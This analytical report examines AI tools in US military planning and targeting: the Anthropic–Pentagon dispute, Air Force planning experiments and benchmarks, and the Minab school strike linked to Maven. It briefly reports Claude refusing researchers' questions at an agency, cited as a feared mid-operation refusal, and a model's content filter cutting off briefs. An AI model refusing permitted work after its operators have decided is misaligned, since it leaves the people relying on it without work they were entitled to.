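Anthropic argues that AI models are not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and it tried to set contractual limits on automated strikes and surveillance. According to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, the dispute arose in talks on a $200 million contract, when the Pentagon rejected any limits from a private contractor. On 3 March 2026 Hegseth used two separate laws to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage.

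The courts have split over the two designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled one "illegal and baseless", as reported in The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

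The appeals court relied on a different safety argument, the Pentagon's fear that people would die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The judges found the fear reasonable and held that this law, unlike the one in the California case, did not require a bad motive.

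Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had still not decided two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

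Whoever wins, the court case will settle little about the risks of faster targeting. Anthropic objected to weapons that strike without a person deciding. Its conditions did not rule out what the Pentagon was doing at the time, which was using Claude to support a bombing campaign in Iran where people approved the targets. Automation bias and changing target lists are problems with this kind of use.

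### The United Nations talks

International negotiators have concentrated on autonomous weapons as well. In November 2026, more than 120 countries met in Geneva and agreed to spend two more years on proposals for rules, without deciding whether the rules would be binding. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia objected. Those three could block the others because the forum requires unanimous agreement. The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for a binding draft within a year and a ban on using autonomous weapons against people. Even a strict treaty on these weapons might not cover software that recommends targets for an officer to approve.

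### The dangers of slower targeting

Defenders of faster targeting reply that people also make terrible mistakes under pressure. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The crew would have done better to trust the system. Warnings about automation bias can do harm if they lead officers to ignore correct data.

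Software can also check more evidence than a tired analyst. After fourteen hours on shift, an analyst may not open every photograph or check its date. A program can compare every target with the whole no-strike list, and could warn that the picture of the barracks is six years old. In the model, this would lower e. A separate program that caught half the errors that hurried reviewers missed would cut wrongful strikes from 10 to 5. The White House memorandum similarly predicts that AI will allow precise operations that minimise civilian harm, but gives no figures.

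A fixed list also goes out of date. If families take shelter under the bridge at midnight, a crew with a fixed plan will bomb it at 3 a.m. unless somebody notices them and stops the strike. Software that kept watching could take the bridge off the list. Continual revision is therefore most dangerous when it adds a target or changes an attack, but it can save lives when it calls off a strike. Commanders' procedures could let software suspend a strike by itself but require a person to approve any other change.

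Delay can also kill people. Suppose a staff is 90 per cent sure that a vehicle is a launcher. A launcher would kill five civilians in a crowded port within the hour, while a mistaken strike would kill 30 people on a bus. Another hour of checking would reduce the chance of a mistake from 10 to 2 per cent. Checking would save 0.08 × 30 = 2.4 lives on average, but waiting would lose 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the staff should strike now. If the launcher would kill only two people, waiting would lose 1.8 lives and the staff should check. The Pentagon already reasons this way about defence against drones. Under a September memo described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system.

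This is a strong argument for speed against launchers and incoming drones. It is much weaker for bridges, depots and barracks, because strikes on them can usually wait an hour. It therefore doesn't justify reviewing every target on a list as quickly as the most urgent ones.

CSET takes a middle position. It expects commanders to benefit from these tools and focuses on how they should use them. It recommends that commanders decide in advance when and where staffs may rely on the software, and that operators pass an exam before using it in lethal operations. Units would need regular recertification, and each would have an officer who records the system's flaws and the users' mistakes, much as the services already record accidents. If those officers also logged how many targets reviewers rejected and why, commanders could start to estimate e and c for their own units.

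## Do AI tools produce sound plans faster?

Judging a plan is harder than timing how long it took to produce. Under US joint doctrine, planners judge a course of action (COA) by whether it is adequate to achieve the mission, feasible with the forces available, acceptable in its costs and risks, distinguishable from the other options, and complete. In the port example, a landing that runs out of fuel on day 10 is not feasible, and a program could detect this from a table. A plan that reopens the port by destroying the town around it may well be feasible, but officers would have to debate whether it was acceptable.

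The experiments so far mostly concern feasibility, on problems that take people minutes or hours.

### Blind judges and an early planning program

The oldest test is also the most carefully designed. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, which the team built with Army and DARPA money and apparently tested in the early 2000s. CADET used no language model. A commander supplied the basic idea as a map sketch and 2 to 20 main tasks. In about 20 seconds on a laptop, CADET expanded this into as many as 500 actions for a brigade or division, with routes, timings, fuel use, losses and likely enemy reactions. Three or four officers usually need two to eight hours for the same work.

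Nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded 20 plans from five scenarios. Human staffs made half of the plans and CADET made the other half. The experimenters disguised some machine plans as handmade and some human plans as machine-made, and never told the judges where a plan came from. On a scale of 1 to 10, where 5 meant typical Army work, CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human staffs' plans averaged 4.4, but CADET was almost a hundred times faster.

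Each judge graded four plans, for a total of only 36 gradings, and the grades varied widely (the standard deviation was about 2). By a rough calculation, CADET's plans could actually have been anywhere from a point and a half worse than the human ones to a point better. Kott and colleagues conclude that the program saved time "without loss of quality", but 36 gradings are not quite enough to show that quality didn't fall.

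In a second test at Fort Leavenworth, one team of eight officers planned by hand and another used CADET and other aids. The aided team finished much sooner, with plans of comparable quality. The experimenters had worried that the software would encourage planning by the book, but saw no sign of it.

Kott and colleagues noticed that officers had trouble following a synchronization matrix that CADET produced, even in the familiar layout. They suspect that the matrix works mainly as shorthand for one's own thinking. This lends some support to the argument that a staff learns less from a plan it did not make.

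### The 400-fold figure

The US Air Force has run the best-known recent experiments, a series in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams get about two weeks to build tools for one part of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight.

SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* dates DASH-1 to April 2025. The sprint dealt with deciding which actions against an object are possible, permissible and desirable. The Air Force said the AI tools made this seven times faster without adding mistakes. Henley (2025), who writes for the Air Force, reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the team's leader also claimed the decisions were better.

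DASH-2 followed in late July. Its task was to choose the best available aircraft or launcher to destroy a target the crew had already identified. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that people produced three COAs in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds.

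The 400-fold figure comes from dividing one rate by the other:

- People: 16 minutes ÷ 3 = 320 seconds per option.
- AI tools: 8 seconds ÷ 10 = 0.8 seconds per option.
- 320 ÷ 0.8 = 400.

Part of the 400-fold speedup comes from counting ten options instead of three. The wait for a complete set fell by a factor of 120, from 960 seconds to 8. A commander who wanted only three options would gain little from the other seven. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, has said that the machines in the 2025 experiments made recommendations 16 times faster. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) repeats that figure alongside other DASH-2 results. Ohlund may have counted some human work that the general left out, but the Air Force has not explained the difference between the two figures.

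Some of the machine plans would not have worked. The general described the errors as subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. A plan might, for example, send a camera-equipped aircraft to find a target under thick cloud. An officer in a hurry could easily approve it because it would still include a route, a time and a weapon. The general blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks.

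The official account sounds more favourable. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true if people also made many mistakes. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and the Air Force thought a single change to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.

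At equal accuracy, software that produces many more plans also produces many more bad ones. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, each problem would have about 90 bad options. An officer who spent one minute on each option would need five hours to read all 300, so in practice the officer will look at whatever the software ranks highest. The share of valid plans among the top three would therefore be more useful than the share among all 300, but the Air Force has not published it.

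### The 97 per cent figure

DASH-3, held in September 2025, involved a harder task. Six companies and one in-house team built tools to generate whole COAs, and American, Canadian and British personnel worked on the same kind of problem without the tools. The problems ranged from routine ones, such as planning an air strike or moving aircraft away from a damaged base, to more unusual ones, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was drifting.

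In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley (2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce options, 48 per cent of which were "viable and tactically valid". The tools took less than a minute, and the best of them scored 97 per cent. This is the strongest published evidence that software can beat trained people on quality as well as speed.

Ohlund described the machine recommendations as "up to 90% faster". This figure and the 400-fold one measure different things. Taking 90 per cent less time is a tenfold gain in speed, while the 400-fold figure counts options per second and equals 99.75 per cent less time per option. The tasks were different too, so the figures don't show that the software became 40 times slower between July and September. The official numbers also don't quite agree, because cutting 19 minutes to under one minute saves about 95 per cent of the time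 rather than 90.

The Air Force has not published its definition of "viable". Ohlund says the tools accounted for risk, fuel, time limits, routes and the mix of forces, so the graders probably checked that the aircraft could reach the target with the right weapons and support. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone tested the plans against an enemy trying to defeat them. The Air Force graded the plans itself and has not named the graders or said whether they knew which plans came from software, which makes this weaker evidence than the CADET test.

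It has also not published the number of plans, the scores of the other tools or the spread among the human crews. The 97 per cent is the best tool's score, while the 48 per cent is apparently an average for the crews, and selecting the best tool after the test tends to overstate its performance. If all seven tools produced viable plans 85 per cent of the time and each submitted 20 plans, the best would score 95 per cent or more about three times in four by luck alone. An 85 per cent tool would still be far better than the crews, so this effect probably explains only a small part of the gap.

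The choice of problem may explain more. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund said the organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training and gave them an hour under pressure. Most knew air operations but not other kinds of operations, and one junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and performance data.

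The people and the AI tools each received about 20 pages of briefing material, including spreadsheets of missiles and jammers. People, unlike the best tools, forgot or misremembered some of it. However, the company behind the 97 per cent figure had converted every spreadsheet and passage of text into a form its software could use. A headquarters in a crisis might have nobody free to do that, or new reports might arrive faster than staff could convert them.

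Some of these conditions are realistic, since real crises also push tired people into unfamiliar problems, and having every missile's range stored in software is a real advantage. The experiment is good evidence that software helps an overloaded crew, but much weaker evidence that it would beat specialists doing their own job with their own data.

Checking also affects how much time the tools save. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to check any plan and always judges it correctly, and that a crew makes one plan every 19 minutes. The average time for each viable plan is then the drafting time plus the checking time, divided by the share of plans that are viable:

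| Source of plans | Drafting | Viable | Time per viable plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19 minutes | 48% | 50 minutes |
| Best DASH-3 tool | 1 minute | 97% | 6.2 minutes |
| A tool with 70% validity | 1 minute | 70% | 8.6 minutes |

Even the weaker tool is almost six times as fast as the crew. But checking now takes most of the time, so cutting drafting from one minute to one second would save little.

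Participants' assessments were more measured than the headline figures. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and told SIGNAL Media that they had "just grasped the edge" of generating COAs. Generating COAs is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's own model. If all 13 took equally long, making one instantaneous would shorten the whole process by about 8 per cent.

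### The 2026 rounds

The Air Force's next experiment, called MASH, joined several steps together in May 2026. One tool recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the weapons, and a third added the supporting forces and generated the COAs. Henley writes in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* that different companies built the tools and Air Force software passed data between them. A real headquarters would also need to pass data between different companies' tools, so showing that this works is useful progress.

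The only speed figure comes from one participant, Captain Adam Sochia. A week earlier, a single tasking had taken the captain's team 50 minutes to an hour, and with the tool they completed five or six in that time. This speedup is far below 400-fold, but it may better indicate what a crew would gain because it covers a larger piece of work with people involved. It could still overstate the tool's effect, because the team had also had a week of practice.

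Operators in MASH judged the software's reasoning while developers sat behind them and changed the software. This setup is good for improving a tool, but the results are a poor measure of its performance because the tool and its judges influence each other. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (July 2026), Ohlund said that analysis was continuing and that early trends matched the previous successes. The article gives no figure for viable plans.

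Another DASH took place in late July 2026. According to Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, it compared baseline runs with runs that used the companies' tools, and the rules of engagement changed while crews were working. The rule change makes the event a better test of replanning than the 2025 rounds. Ohlund said it also used game theory and gave crews ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. The Air Force used software to measure each trial as it happened, but its account includes no times or error rates.

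### Student staffs and mission analysis

A headquarters has to define the problem it plans for, whereas DASH crews received one already defined. Two experiments at US staff colleges looked at this earlier part of planning.

At the Army's Command and General Staff College, 14 students carried out mission analysis in the usual way while two others used AI agents. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, April 2026) explains how the pair divided the work among the agents. One agent read the orders and doctrine and listed tasks, constraints and risks. A second studied the enemy and the terrain, and a third combined the results into a mission statement and a timeline. A fourth, added later, wrote the slides. The agents ran on models equivalent to GPT-4.1, which were already old.

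The 14 students took about five hours, while the pair took two, including an hour to set up the agents. That is about 70 person-hours against four, so the saving in labour was much larger than the saving in elapsed time. The AI briefing reached "60% equivalence" with the human one, or 90 per cent without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents could describe but not draw. It also lacked risk assessments, because the pair's instructions had not covered them properly.

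Equivalence is an awkward measure of soundness because it treats the students' briefing as perfect. The AI version would lose marks for not repeating a student mistake and could gain none for noticing something the students had missed. The article describes the AI's problem and mission statements as clearer than the students', but that clarity could not raise its score. The comparison also had only one team on each side, and the article does not say who scored the briefings or whether the scorers knew which was which.

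Chapa and Cantu studied more teams at the Marine college but did not score their plans, so their study cannot show whether the language model improved them. It does offer evidence of how teams take up a new tool, drawn from surveys and the vendor's records of how often students used the model. The few students who kept using it after mission analysis reported better answers, perhaps because they had learned to ask better questions or because those who got poor answers had given up. Many of the others had become frustrated when they could not get anything useful from their prompts.

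The best evidence on the quality of mission analysis comes from *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark that did not include any human teams. It tested 20 language models on ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents that were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Military planners wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the models' briefs. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 per cent of them.

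Models did best on requirements whose answer was stated in one document, meeting 58 per cent of them on average. They met only 33 per cent when they had to infer a judgement that no document contained. They were good at repeating the limits in their orders, but poor at working out what the commander would need to know (31 per cent) and where the decision points would fall (38 per cent), which is a serious weakness for adaptive planning.

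About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions. One packet named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 referred only to "willing regional partners". The phrase is accurate, but it doesn't tell a staff which governments it could ask for an airfield. Omissions like this help explain how a DASH tool could score 97 per cent while the best model here scored 62. A grader who asks whether a plan would work may not notice what it leaves out, whereas MA-Bench checks plans against a list of what they should contain. The briefs also made errors in what they did include, typically three to five each, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

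A score of 62 per cent may not be a failing grade, because the benchmark has no human score to compare it with, and in Fallesen's review real staffs often skipped whole steps. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also capped each brief at 3,000 words, and GPT-6 Astra's score rose by about 8 points without the cap. The planners agreed only moderately in their grading. When four of them graded the same 190 items, they split evenly on 26. The lead author and two colleagues work for Scale AI, and a low score for models working alone leaves room for the company's multi-step planning software to do better. Scale AI has not yet published a score for Thunderforge.

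More reasoning time made little consistent difference to the scores, so waiting longer for an answer may not fix the omissions. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter also cut off every brief in one of the ten crises and four out of five in another, so a staff that relied on one model would need a backup.

### Plans against an enemy who responds

This evidence largely lacks an enemy who responds. CADET used rules to estimate enemy reactions, and the enemy in COA-GPT's game mostly stayed near the bridges. *AdvPlan-Bench* (2026), one of two recent benchmarks that suggest how much this might matter, tested fixed plans against different kinds of enemy reply in 150 invented scenarios. The plans won 90 per cent of the time against a random reply, about 81 per cent when the enemy picked the best of eight replies, and 70 per cent against replies from a language-model policy. The same plans therefore lost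 three times as often against the language-model policy as against random replies.

These are abstract contests scored by the same software, so the exact percentages mean little for a real war. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026), which describes a similar benchmark, warns that its combat calculation is not a validated model. The direction of the results is still believable, because a plan that looks viable on paper, including a human one, will usually look worse once somebody tries to beat it.

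Field conditions also cause problems. Kommersant's *Тяжело в учении, нелегко в бою* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of American press reports, describes a US Army exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. Servers overheated at 40°C, batteries failed, drones lost contact behind mountains and digital maps were sometimes unavailable. The Army's new command system, which uses AI for planning and supply, still performed very well. The planning software can therefore work in a desert, but its map will be out of date if the drones that supply its data have lost their connection.

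The results of these experiments apply mostly to small, urgent problems. The lost bridge in the earlier example resembles a DASH task, with a few units, known routes and a decision due within the hour. Software would probably give that brigade workable options sooner than its staff could, and an officer's review would catch some of the errors. The staff college trial adds decent evidence that agents can write much of a mission analysis.

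None of this evidence shows that AI can write a sound OPLAN. A theatre plan runs for months, depends on allies and political aims, and contains assumptions that nobody can look up. A plan can also fail even if each step is viable on its own. If a plan had 20 linked parts and each was sound 97 per cent of the time, all 20 would be sound only about 54 per cent of the time, unless somebody caught the errors. In the War College's Pacific game, Donovan's plan failed at one such link because it didn't account for limited resources.

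### A decisive trial

A better trial would use experienced headquarters staffs and a problem of the right size, such as reopening the port over sixty days. Organisers would randomly assign the staffs to three groups. One would plan as staffs do now, another would use a shared data platform without AI, and the third would use the same platform with AI agents. Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of the AI from the effect of putting scattered files in one place.

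All the staffs would receive the same messy documents, some of them wrong. They would play against officers who wanted to win and were free to change their own plan. Partway through, an ally would close its airfields or the political aim would change, and the staffs would have to replan. Judges would grade each initial plan and every revision against criteria published beforehand, without knowing which group had produced it. The organisers would record how the game ended and how long every step took, including the checking.

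AI agents make such a trial harder to interpret. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices and finds that they are designed for systems that stay much the same after the test. An agent may choose new sources, call new tools or accumulate memory, so the version in a headquarters can differ from the one that passed, even if nobody has updated it. The organisers would therefore need to run the same problem several times to see how much the plans vary. Richard and colleagues also recommend limiting the claims to particular missions and setting conditions under which the evidence expires.

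The number of staffs a trial needs depends on how large the benefit is. If AI raised the share of sound plans from 48 to 97 per cent, matching the best tool's lead in DASH-3, about a dozen independent plans from each group would normally be enough to detect it. If the real gain were from 50 to 70 per cent, still a worthwhile improvement, each group would need to produce more than 90. According to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, a planning team needs a week or more just to write one mission analysis, so the larger trial may be impractical. The Pentagon could run the smaller one, which would show whether anything like the DASH-3 advantage holds at the level where commanders write OPLANs.

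The Air Force could start by publishing what it already has from its July 2026 experiment, which included runs with and without the tools, as well as rules that changed partway through. It could release the number of plans, the grading criteria and every tool's score without identifying the companies.

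## Can people still check the targets?

The Air Force's experiments measured how often plans were workable, but could not measure how often a reviewer stops a wrongful strike. Evidence on that comes from combat, mostly the US war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The evidence is patchy because the Pentagon has released very few of its records. Outsiders rely largely on anonymous officials who spoke to reporters and who do not always agree.

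### The pace of the strikes on Iran

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total had reached 5,500 by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), which carried the Washington Post's reporting. After the first day, US forces hit an average of about 410 targets a day.

On the first day, US forces hit a target every 86 seconds, and afterwards one every three and a half minutes. These figures are a poor guide to how long anyone spent checking, because several people can review different targets at the same time and much of the work came before the war. Israel's army said the two allies had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. A former senior defence official told the Post that the United States had developed plans and targets for a war with Iran over decades. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps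 a database of thousands of possible targets, and each entry has an agency that is supposed to keep it current.

Even thousands of hours of preparation would leave little time for each target. By 11 March the United States and Israel had hit about 8,900 targets between them. If the preparation took 5,000 hours, that would be an average of about 34 minutes per target, including finding it. Some targets also got much less attention than others. Planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the attack, and three people who know the vetting process told the Post that older entries may not have had a fresh check.

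The last stage was very short. The New Indian Express, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, which left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries the investigation, reports that the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, and that staff used Maven to do in several minutes much of the list-building that had taken hours in earlier conflicts.

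A rough sum shows how many people a proper check would have needed. Suppose a reviewer takes 30 minutes to compare recent imagery with the old file and look for civilians nearby. For 1,000 targets that is 500 hours of work, or about 42 people on 12-hour shifts for one day. The number falls quickly if the work can start earlier:

| Time per target | Hours for 1,000 targets | People needed to finish in one day | People needed over five days |
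|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 83 | 7 | 2 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 42 | 9 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 167 | 34 |

At the later pace of 410 targets a day, half-hour checks would have occupied about 17 people each day.

A force the size of the US military could find that many people. It once had around 200 working on civilian harm alone, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Finding people with the right skills would be harder. In The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led Project Maven, calls targeting a moribund career field and says that even in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

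The pace of the campaign therefore did not make checking impossible, but commanders had to set aside people and days for it, and reviewers needed evidence other than the record they were checking. In the case of a school in southern Iran on the first morning of the war, reviewers seem to have had neither enough time and staff nor any separate evidence.

### The strike on the Minab school

Two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab about an hour after the bombing began, while parents were arriving to take their children home. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

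Counts of the dead differ. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Amnesty International counted 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Some of the disagreement may come from confusion over the number 168, which Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported in March as the minimum number of children and adults killed in total.

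Admiral Cooper of Central Command ordered an inquiry in March and appointed a general from outside the command to lead it, who submitted a report in April. In late October the Pentagon still had not published it, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold it back until after the midterm elections. The account of what happened therefore comes from satellite images and from people who described the inquiry to reporters.

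The school stands on land that used to be part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, so the site's military label was once correct. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a barrier separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. A play area appears on Google Earth from 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had a website. Just Security notes that the Guard's navy still used other buildings on the same block, and that those were lawful targets.

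The US record still classified the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, according to Bloomberg's sources. One person told the Post that the building was on the target list as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot on the list in the same area, but could not say whether US forces had mistaken the school for the depot or had aimed at the depot and missed.

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and entered a remark about them in a digital tool. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), also based on Bloomberg's reporting, the remark had no effect because the tool wasn't connected to the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the official source for targets. The MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual typing. Other people reviewed the same building several times in later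 years, but none of them updated the database. According to the New York Times, targeting officials were using imagery that nobody had refreshed for seven years.

MIDB is also the national database for no-strike lists. A reviewer who checked the school against the no-strike list would therefore have been comparing the database with itself and would probably have found nothing wrong.

In the last days of February, planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Guard's navy ranked high among the targets. The Minab record went into Maven with the other potential targets, and people involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that the site came out among those recommended for the first day.

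By then the military had apparently been warned that such records were old. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling users to re-verify out-of-date entries, and that senior commanders set the alerts aside. According to the summary in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old, and analysts could not update all of it in time. They started with mobile and more threatening targets and left fixed sites such as the one at Minab largely unverified. Two people told Cohen that commanders went ahead for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

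Two further checks could have caught the mistake. One was a review by Central Command's civilian harm mitigation team, whose staff map civilian life around a target and suggest less harmful ways to attack it. Nobody from the team looked at the Minab site. Defence Secretary Hegseth's cuts had reduced the team from ten people to one, and officials also told Bloomberg that the command had chosen not to involve it in planning. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were never compulsory. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

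The other was target vetting, an optional process in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip this for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command vetted targets before the war, but it is not clear whether it used this process.

Many people still handled the Minab target. The usual process involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders. If five reviewers worked independently and each had an even chance of noticing an error, all five would miss it only once in 32 times. In the Minab case the reviewers were not independent, because they all relied on the same classification, and another reviewer with the same file would have added very little. According to The New Indian Express's summary, confidence in that classification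 stayed high at every stage.

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff also expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and that it's unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software failed. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise.

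These accounts are hard to reconcile. If the targeting platform displayed warnings about old records, it is odd that staff waited for Maven to produce one, and odder that confidence in the label stayed high. Perhaps the warnings appeared in the database but Maven did not carry them over, or perhaps senior commanders saw and dismissed them, while officers further down the chain took the absence of a warning as a good sign. The inquiry's report presumably settles this, which is one of the stronger reasons to publish it.

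### Old data, haste or AI

Three weeks after the strike, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials blamed the people who compile target lists. By their account, the compound would have been a deliberate target, and analysts had missed the new walls and had missed, or failed to record, public information about the school. Albergotti wrote that AI would be unlikely to make this error, since a program could have compared the images or searched the internet. Officials similarly told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably an ordinary human mistake.

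They are probably right that the error began when people let a wrong label enter or stay in a database, and that no program generated it. But Albergotti wrote before the reports about the bypassed alerts and the reliance on Maven. Whatever AI might have done with the satellite images, the AI that Central Command was using took in the bad record and recommended the school as a target.

Reports differ on how much the software contributed. The Post's sources said Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Military Times reported that the Claude model inside Maven ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps find points of interest for intelligence officers. The legal drafts matter most for checking, because a lawyer who receives a competent draft about a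 Revolutionary Guard facility will probably test the reasoning and may never ask whether the facility exists.

Bad data can also lead to a wrongful strike without any AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that officers had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and that none of the databases used to validate targets had the embassy's current address. The close resemblance to Minab is the best reason to think that old data was the main cause there too. If the record had been correct, US forces presumably would not have attacked the school, however rushed the staff was and whatever software it used.

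Several people reviewed the building in peacetime between 2019 and 2026, and having more time did not help them, so haste is only part of the explanation. It does explain why the last safeguard failed. Analysts sensibly refreshed the mobile and dangerous targets first, because those could do the most harm if missed. Commanders then struck the unrefreshed fixed sites on the same day, although a building that had stood for more than ten years would still have been there on the fourth day. They might answer that a naval base is a much more valuable target on the first morning, before its boats and crews scatter. That is a fair reason to hit the piers at once, but a weak one for hitting a two-storey building that nobody had looked at recently.

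Minab is poor evidence against adaptive targeting itself, because nobody revised this target. An adaptive system that worked as its advocates describe would have found the 2019 remark and taken the school off the list. The campaign's software could quickly change which sites to strike first, but it was connected to a database that people updated by hand, if at all. Any headquarters that buys planning software before it repairs its data will have the same dangerous combination.

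AI may also have contributed through scale. As noted earlier, one Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had once taken 2,000, which suggests that a staff without it would have struggled to prepare 1,000 targets for a single day. A slower staff might have reached the school on its target list a week later, after someone had looked at a new picture, or never. This is guesswork, but it is the most plausible way the software could have made the strike more likely, and neither Palantir's denial nor what the officials told Albergotti addresses it.

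The legal criticism focuses on verification. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September the UN mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The staffing calculation supports that view. Even a five-minute look at a recent public map would probably have shown the play area, and seven people could have spent five minutes on each of the 1,000 targets in one day. Analysts could search a stored copy of the map to avoid entering a secret target list into a public website.

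The military was also slow to learn from the strike. After a notable attack, DIA analysts almost always carry out a third, fuller stage of damage assessment, using all the imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered one for Minab by early July. They also said Central Command had shared what it learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran, possibly from records just as old. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that it took so long because the failures went back years. Even so, the military could have issued a one-page warning about old labels on fixed sites without waiting for the inquiry.

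### Barisha, Somalia and Gaza

An older case links the software more directly to civilian casualties. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American sensors were watching the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven's image-recognition software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. The vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two of them died, and the third, a father of five named Barakat, lost his right arm.

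The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. The software's role became public only this year, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

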